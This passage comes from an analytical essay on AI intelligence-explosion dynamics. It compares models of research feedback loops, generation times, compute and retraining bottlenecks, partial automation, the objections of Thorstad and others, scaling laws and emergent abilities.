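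Cunningham and colleagues estimate *d* using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They count one point on the index as one natural-log unit of capability. Models gain about 6.5 points when training compute rises 2.7-fold (one natural-log unit), and the calculation assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute. So *d* is 6.5, and the loop reaches the threshold if *c* is at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that one more point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

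Has it added that much? In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The loop strength is then:

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

That is well short of 1. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold.

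Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it relies on what engineers said about their own work and because labour is only one input to research. A second method also gives a lower estimate. Older studies imply that one point on the index is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. If companies divide their spending sensibly, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. Even at 30 per cent, AI labour would have to account for about half of research spending for the loop to reach 1. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI has reported that the part of its research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

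Two other uncertainties could push the result above the threshold. The 9 per cent figure is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would be the same, but each of the last four points would be worth 17 per cent, for a loop strength of 1.1. The growth rate of efficiency is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. With research effort still tripling, that would make the return to research 2.1 and the loop strength 1.2.

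The calculation gives some reason to think the loop was not sustaining itself, but the data could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to get stronger, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### What a loop below the threshold does

A loop strength of 0.6 still speeds up progress substantially. Suppose growth in people and chips alone would raise efficiency by 20 per cent a year. The better AI that results adds about 12 percentage points, the improvement from those adds another 7, then 4, and so on. With the unrounded strength of 0.585, the total is 20/(1 − 0.585), or 48 per cent a year, which is 2.4 times the growth from people and chips alone.

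The gains can't keep compounding by themselves. If companies stopped adding people and chips, each round would return less than the one before. With β at about 1 and efficiency initially tripling each year, the growth rate would halve in a little over two years, compared with eleven months without any help from AI.

The multiplier also rises steeply before the threshold, from 5 at a loop strength of 0.8 to 10 at 0.9. A laboratory whose loop strengthened from 0.6 to 0.9 might eventually see its growth quadruple without entering a self-sustaining phase. If its loop strength later passed 1, there would be no sudden jump in this model. Progress would already be fast, and the difference would only become clear later, when growth kept rising without more people and chips.

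In reality the number of chips can grow, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in the condition by adding their strengths to that of the research loop. The total could exceed 1 even if research alone contributed 0.6. The economic loops are slower, though, because people have to build the factories and data centres.

### Growth spurts

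The loop strength probably varies, although the discussion above assumes it is constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until that part no longer matters much.

Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that use 50 units of compute each, and AI helps to improve only the second. When the second part becomes ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises by 82 per cent. Another tenfold improvement brings the total down to 50.5, a gain of only 9 per cent. The second part's influence on overall efficiency equals its share of the total compute, which has dropped from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. A loop that began above the threshold would by then be far below it, and progress would stall until AI could improve the first part as well.

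A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much further. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less in choosing an architecture, where a test takes many resources.

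Spurts are the most jump-like events in this model, but they are small. In the example, total efficiency can at most double. At a normal pace of threefold a year, doubling takes between seven and eight months, so even if AI doubled it in one month, the discontinuity would be less than seven months of normal progress. The greater danger is that a spurt leads to bad forecasts. Forecasters might announce an intelligence explosion if they measured the loop in the middle of a spurt, or conclude that none was possible if they measured it at the end.

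### The time each generation takes

The continuous equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. But a better training method helps only after someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. The generation time, which is the calendar time for one pass around the loop, can matter more than the size of the gain.

Fermi's pile shows how much the time between generations matters. Its reaction rate doubled only every two minutes because it relied on a small fraction of neutrons that uranium's fission products released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky similarly compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold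 in a year. This is why he expects an AI to start by improving its own code rather than by building new chip factories.

Ord takes the idea further and asks what happens to singular growth when improvements arrive in steps. Suppose each generation adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², the value becomes infinite by the end of the first generation, when the stepwise value has only reached 2. The stepwise value stays finite after any finite number of generations because each one adds a finite amount.

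Growth in steps is singular only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains, added together, have no upper limit.

Generation times have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee that. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. If it takes 1/*n*² years, infinitely many generations fit into about 20 months. The gains can be tiny, and can even shrink like 1/*n*, because their sum still grows without limit. The conditions on times and gains must both hold, however strongly one of them is met.

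In 1985, Solomonoff calculated what would happen if machines took over the research that makes computers faster. Suppose researchers double computing speed every two years, and machines running on those computers then replace them. The machines' first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. In this calculation, the doubling times (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

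Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make anything new:

| Time | Speed in Solomonoff's calculation | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The two cases are identical for 45 months. Then the floor on doubling time takes effect, and speed has doubled only five times by year 4. After that, speed grows 16-fold every year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

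Ord thinks some floor of this kind is very likely. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the improvements would soon run out. Better basic training takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate while machines take over and generation times fall, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off near some limit.

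If he is right, a period of acceleration is quite possible, but we should not expect singular growth. Suppose a laboratory measured growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after. If this pattern continued for a year, capability would rise about 310-fold, yet growth of this kind never becomes singular. Whether growth becomes singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, which no measurement over a limited period can settle. The condition of Cunningham and colleagues can therefore show that progress is accelerating now, but not how far it will go.

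The theorem is less useful for telling fast growth from slow. A regulator would have far more to fear from one of Ord's nonsingular cases than from one of his singular ones. In the nonsingular case, each generation multiplies A by 2^A and generation times shrink like 1/*n*. If A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year, A has 620 digits after 25 months. In the singular case, each generation adds only 1/*n* to A and generation times shrink like 1/*n*^1.01. With the same start, the singularity takes about a century to arrive, and A is still below 12 after ten years.

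### A reproduction number for research

The Zeno condition is about the distant end of the process. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, looks at a single turn of the loop, as an epidemiologist does when estimating how many people each patient infects. His reproduction number is:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of research, and χ is the fraction of this that survives testing and is used in the next system. The denominator σ is how much harder further progress has become. If a gain could raise productivity by 60 per cent, half of that survives, and progress becomes 20 per cent harder, R is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Gains grow from cycle to cycle when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below.

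Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold. Burtsev's model adds the delay before an improvement leads to better research. However much a laboratory spends, a gain can multiply by at most R in each cycle. If R is 1.5, the maximum is 2.25-fold a year with a six-month cycle and about fivefold with a three-month cycle. Beyond a certain point, only shorter cycles speed up the amplification.

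Spending more doesn't change R in the basic model. A laboratory with twice the budget gets its AI's help sooner, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Money and effort can therefore make progress very fast even when R is below 1. Progress can also be slow when R is slightly above 1, and look ordinary for some time.

R eventually falls if a research approach has a limit, because ideas get harder to find as the limit comes closer. Burtsev simulated five levels of feedback under this assumption:

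| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures are not forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts, whose dates now look late, and chose most of the other numbers for illustration, so the proportions are more interesting than the absolute figures. At a feedback strength of 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet the second stage is 19 years shorter than without feedback. At 15, the first stage is about five times as fast and the second 160 times as fast. A moderate speed-up on the way to AGI would therefore be poor evidence that the speed-up in the next stage will also be moderate. Even the most extreme of these curves is continuous. A scientific breakthrough that moved the limit further away would raise R at once, but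 capability itself would only start to climb faster.

A laboratory that measures only its own loop might also fail to notice when the threshold is crossed. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.6, and each unit of gain at one also produces 0.5 units at the other through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain the process alone, but their combined R is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

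### When a smooth climb arrives in large steps

None of these models contains a sudden jump in the underlying capability, apart from the steps between generations. The size of the jump the public sees depends on how much progress happens between two releases.

In Chan and colleagues' scenario, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. If models were then released every three months, each new model would bring two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord worries about steps of this kind, but they are well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

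With a minimum generation time of three months, Solomonoff's machines improve 16-fold a year. If efficiency had been tripling every year before that, a yearly release would be about 18 months ahead of trend. For the release to be ten years ahead, efficiency would have to improve about 177,000-fold (3^11) in that year, doubling about every three weeks.

Whether compounding gains would look like a jump depends largely on how quickly one round of improvement can follow another. Yudkowsky allows for an AI that goes from its first sustained self-improvement to superintelligence in days or even seconds, mostly by changing its own code. If that is possible, the entire rise could happen between two releases. If every important improvement needs months of training, the same returns on research would produce a steep rise that people could observe as it happened.

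## Limits set by experiments, retraining and uneven automation

AI companies test ideas on thousands of chips, train each leading model for months, and rely on people for the work that models still do badly. Sceptics have cited all three as reasons why progress will not accelerate out of control. But these limits can slow progress without making it smoother, and suddenly removing one could cause a jump in capability.

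### More researchers, the same number of chips

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. AI then gives it the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, but no more chips. If every idea needs its own experiment, the laboratory still gets only 100 results a week. Economists would call researchers and chips complements in this case. If the new researchers could learn as much from smaller trials or from thinking harder about old results, labour would be a substitute for compute, and progress could become many times faster.

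Real cases lie somewhere in between. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to researchers when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A standard formula for the speed of progress, Y, with both inputs equally important at the start, is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is compute and L is labour, each measured as a multiple of today's amount. If K stays at 1, progress speeds up by these factors:

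| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity is below 1, progress has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. This limit may be hard to notice early on, because the first three rows differ much less at 10 times the labour than at 100 times.

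In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per researcher. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, and researchers may need experiments of nearly the same size. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

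Under the first estimate, AI systems doing research could set off an explosion as long as ideas did not become harder to find too quickly. Under the second, they could do so only if each improvement made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion without them. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which estimate is right. They had 27 observations, one for each company and year, and assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If it changed much over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Another way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89, below the threshold. But even an elasticity of 0.89 allows progress to become about 325 times as fast.

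In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that the need for experiments limits how fast AI software can improve. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They think this would be an odd coincidence if experiments did not matter. They also cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, they say, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research may be an exception, but they consider such an acceleration unlikely by default.

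An elasticity of exactly 1 would weaken the loop without setting a maximum speed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a case in which compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research. Better AI researchers then improve only the remaining third, so returns of 1.2 to 1.9, which would have been enough for acceleration, fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. The essay proposes experiments to settle such questions, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

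### Whether AI research resembles manufacturing

The most detailed reply is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Tom Davidson for the research institute Forethought. Economists' estimates imply a maximum speed for AI software progress of about 2 to 100 times today's. Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible, because unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and make every piece of software more efficient. AI research has much more room for such improvements than a washing-machine factory does.

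He also doubts that the estimates apply so far outside the range of the data. Economists typically observe ratios of labour to capital that vary by a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. Their studies measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Long-run estimates of the elasticity are also higher than short-run ones, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around an abundant input. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise in days.

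Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. But the world can run fewer of those than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips. Davidson argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

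He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, over a whole year with compute held constant, progress could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm change. Ten years of progress in one year would put AI nine years ahead of trend, just short of a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

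### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Davidson's case is weaker if small experiments miss the best ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that small experiments often miss them. Most of the innovations tested in the paper gave small compute savings that were about the same at every scale. Combined, these savings were less than tenfold, roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 compute levels.

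Two changes whose value grows with scale accounted for 88 per cent of the improvement, measured logarithmically. They were the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and a new rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The 88 per cent figure relies on extrapolation from smaller models, not direct measurement at the largest scale.

This would make discoveries hard to recognise in small trials. A new method might be no more efficient than the old one at 10^20 operations, but double its relative efficiency with every hundredfold increase in compute. It would be eight times as efficient as the old method at 10^26 operations, but a laboratory that tested it only at 10^20 would discard it. The automated searches that use tiny models may therefore be good at finding the kind of improvement that has mattered least.

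A laboratory can test an idea at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend, which would reveal the growing advantage in this example. But extrapolation can go wrong. The rule that Chinchilla replaced was extrapolated from smaller runs, and it led companies to train models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

Forecasting is also harder because efficiency gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that the efficiency of basic training has improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. If companies stopped adding compute, part of the faster growth might disappear even with better researchers, which makes an explosion driven by software alone less likely.

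A shortage of experimental compute slows and smooths progress. New chips arrive over months and years. If progress can be at most five times as fast as today, each quarterly release adds at most 15 months of progress at today's pace.

The shortage could end more abruptly. Suppose AI researchers have produced 10,000 ideas and the laboratory can test 100 a month, so testing them all would take more than eight years. If someone then finds a reliable way to test ideas with a hundredth of the compute, the laboratory can clear the backlog in a month. It would gain much less than eight years of progress if it had already tested its most promising ideas. The jump would be largest if nobody had been able to tell which ideas were promising.

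### The need to train each model again

Even a laboratory that can run plenty of experiments has to train a new model before it can benefit from most of what it learns, and training a leading model takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates how much this retraining would delay an acceleration after AI takes over all AI research.

The note first assumes that software has to double in efficiency about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, the laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this with a sixth doubling, by training an equally capable model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. Acceleration then takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20 per cent longer. Retraining has the most effect on the fastest scenarios.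 In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the laboratory would need two.

A second calculation starts when the first AI able to do all AI research has just finished training, with progress at about ten times today's pace. From then on, half of the training compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to further training. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in the equations (in reality, some limit would intervene):

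| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Long training runs roughly triple the time, while one-month runs roughly double it. The delay is much longer than 20 per cent because this calculation starts with long runs and rapid research. If AI took over research gradually, companies would already have shortened their training runs. Retraining therefore causes more delay when automation is sudden than when it is gradual.

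The calculation with retraining leaves out improvements to existing models, such as fine-tuning, better tools and cheaper ways to run them. If a laboratory could get most of its gains this way, its progress would be closer to the first column of results. The experiments with systems that edit their own surrounding software give some reason to doubt that it could, since their gains soon shrank while the underlying model stayed the same.

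Retraining slows progress and makes it less smooth. If algorithms double in efficiency every month, then by the end of a three-month training run, a laboratory will know methods eight times as efficient as those it used in the run. The next model gets all these improvements at once. At a normal pace of threefold a year, an eightfold gain takes almost two years. With one-month runs, each new model would gain only twofold, equal to less than eight months of normal progress.

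With a method for adding new discoveries to an existing model without retraining, the model would gain all the accumulated improvements at once. In this example, that would be a jump of at most two years of progress. Progress would then come in smaller steps but accelerate sooner.

### Partly automated research

Both of Forethought's retraining calculations assume that AI can do all of the research, which is still far from true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the share of all research that agents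 could do is probably lower.

Some researchers use agents very heavily, with bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). But The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that in OpenAI's earlier figures, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired more compute, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

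When one part of a researcher's job speeds up, their overall output rises by less. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, the new code is as useful as the old, and they divide their time sensibly. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, research output per person rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold.

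Other elasticities give almost the same answer:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

When coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much code. If the two were perfect complements, even instant coding could only double code output, because researchers could at most double their time on everything else. Researchers spend more time on coding if it is a good substitute, and part of the increase then comes from the extra hours.

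The weakest assumption is that each line of code is as useful as before. AI tends to use more lines for the same job, and people ask it for programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. If nearly half of the new code is padding, the gain falls from 2.8-fold to about 2.1-fold. Research also needs compute. If labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, making researchers 2.8 times as productive without adding compute speeds up research only 1.7-fold.

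### How much the last human tasks matter

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's components become faster and the rest do not, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. He expects similar bottlenecks to limit self-improvement, because every important part would have to speed up at once.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, agrees that work which only people can do limits progress, but shows that the limit can rise very quickly as such work becomes rarer. His model divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do. If people do the remaining fraction *h*, research can be at most (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ)) times as productive as it was with people alone, however much AI labour is available. Here σ is the elasticity between tasks, and his central value is 0.61:

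| Share of tasks that still need people | Maximum gain, perfect complements | Maximum gain, elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 134,000-fold |

Thorstad's example corresponds to perfect complements. If tasks can substitute for each other at all, abundant work on the automated ones partly makes up for a shortage of work on the rest, and the maximum is much higher. In this model, an explosion therefore does not require full automation, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

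An explosion also requires the AI systems that do research to run on less computing power. If AI learns to do more tasks while the number of chips and their efficiency stay fixed, the same AI labour has to cover more work. Tadepalli calculates a return for each requirement, and both must exceed 1. The return on doing more tasks is 3.45, with a 95 per cent range from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

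The first return is higher than the second but less certain. Tadepalli derives it from the length of tasks that models can complete, and assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length and none above it. OpenAI's agents do far better at monitoring than at writing serving code, so the type of task probably matters as well as its length. If a few kinds of short task remain very hard for AI, the human share will shrink more slowly than he estimates. His model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

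The usual tests are also of limited use for predicting which tasks will remain unautomated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks mostly test software engineering, while research also involves generating ideas and choosing among them. Erdil and Barnett think that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job would already be able to do most other jobs, so automation would transform the wider economy first. Their main example is the work of medical scientists, in which they judged that only 6 of 14 tasks could be done by abstract reasoning alone. AI research involves much less physical work than medicine, so automating it might not require such broad abilities, though it does involve long projects and working with other people.

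Uneven automation slows progress and also smooths it as long as AI takes over tasks one by one, but progress could speed up abruptly as the last tasks are automated. If tasks are perfect complements, reducing the share of work left to humans from 50 to 40 per cent raises the maximum speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while reducing it from 5 to 1 per cent raises the maximum from 20 to 100 times. At 100 times today's pace, ten years of progress would take about five weeks and could happen between two quarterly releases.

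Automating the last human task could cause a sudden jump only if the other limits on progress were already weak. If the supply of experiments limits the speedup to five times, automating that task cannot raise it to 100 times. Tadepalli's model also has no last task, because each doubling of the length of tasks that AI can do removes a constant percentage of the remaining human work. The most dangerous case would be a laboratory with abundant compute and short training runs, where a single kind of human judgment was the main thing limiting progress.

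### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often slows down. World population, for example, once grew so fast that a 1960 forecast predicted it would become infinite by 2026.

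This is a good objection to extrapolating a curve forever, and Ord's analysis of generation times also supports it. But a sudden jump would not require growth to accelerate through many orders of magnitude. If progress became ten times as fast for a year and then slowed, it would fall short of a singularity but still leave society very little time to adapt.

Thorstad's second argument compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and people into the research. He adds that AI researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it. This holds for each individual idea, but in the growth models of the previous section, progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows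 faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's argument does not establish which grows faster, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 suggests the two rates are close.

Chips also face limits from heat, factory costs and transistor size, since transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits matter less if the acceleration comes from better software running on existing chips. Thorstad replies that decades of work may have brought algorithms close to their best possible performance too. The compute needed for a given capability has kept falling since he wrote, which suggests that algorithms were not very close to that limit then, though it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

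Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of the software and research tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR figures that Tadepalli cites, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. It meets Thorstad's challenge, but compute was growing exponentially too, so it is not evidence that AI could sustain the growth by itself.

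Thorstad is more persuasive about Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which links intelligence to the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

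Thorstad says much less about sudden jumps. He accepts that one or more sharp leaps could in theory take AI to superintelligence, but asks for an argument that this is at all likely. His other objections do not rule out such leaps, because they concern growth that must continue over many rounds, while a single large discovery could produce a leap in one round.

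## What observed scaling shows

A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so it tends to come first. Christiano bases much of his case for continuous progress on this. He expects an AI slightly less intelligent than the best to bring almost as much economic growth and military power, so the most capable AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

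### Precursors and their effects

Yudkowsky agrees that precursors nearly always exist, but doubts that they have nearly the same effects as what they precede. An hour before Fermi's pile reached its threshold, it was almost there but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that an AI with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later system need not have 95 per cent of its ability. He asks which company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. Investment can widen the gap further, because a laboratory might spend $100 million on scaling up a system only after an exciting result, which the slightly worse system never produced.

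Competition between language models since then gives Christiano's premise a good deal of support. At the start of September 2026, the four best public models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, were within 1.4 points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. That gap is about five weeks of progress at the recent rate. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was a little over four months behind the best model.

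Customers are also already paying for AI systems weaker than AGI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But AI revenue is still well under 1 per cent of world output, so weaker AI has not yet transformed the world in the way Christiano described.

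Yudkowsky's doubts also fit some of the record. Use of OpenAI's models grew enormously with only a small change in capability. ChatGPT reached roughly 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, although OpenAI had been selling access to fairly similar models for most of that year.

### Smooth loss and uneven skills

Language models improve so predictably on one measure that researchers speak of scaling laws. The measure is loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the word fragment that really comes next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper behind the Chinchilla rule, fitted this formula:

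L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of fragments in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so increasing both N and D tenfold costs a hundred times as much compute:

| Weights | Fragments of text | Operations | Loss | Typical probability of the right fragment |
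|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 2.18 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 14% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 16% |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the models in the fit, but such extrapolations have worked well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

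If a successor differs from its predecessor only in size, its loss will therefore be largely predictable. Its skills may be harder to predict, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one fragment of text in 10,000 is the single-digit answer to a sum. A model that guesses randomly among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those fragments, and a model that has mastered arithmetic has a loss of almost zero. Mastering arithmetic lowers the average loss by only 0.00023, too little to notice on a graph.

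In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of skills that seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this rise.

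A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong characters, it improved smoothly. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain sudden abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

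A task of twenty steps shows how this happens. If a model must get every step right, and mistakes are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step multiplied by itself twenty times:

| Accuracy per step | Success on all twenty steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |

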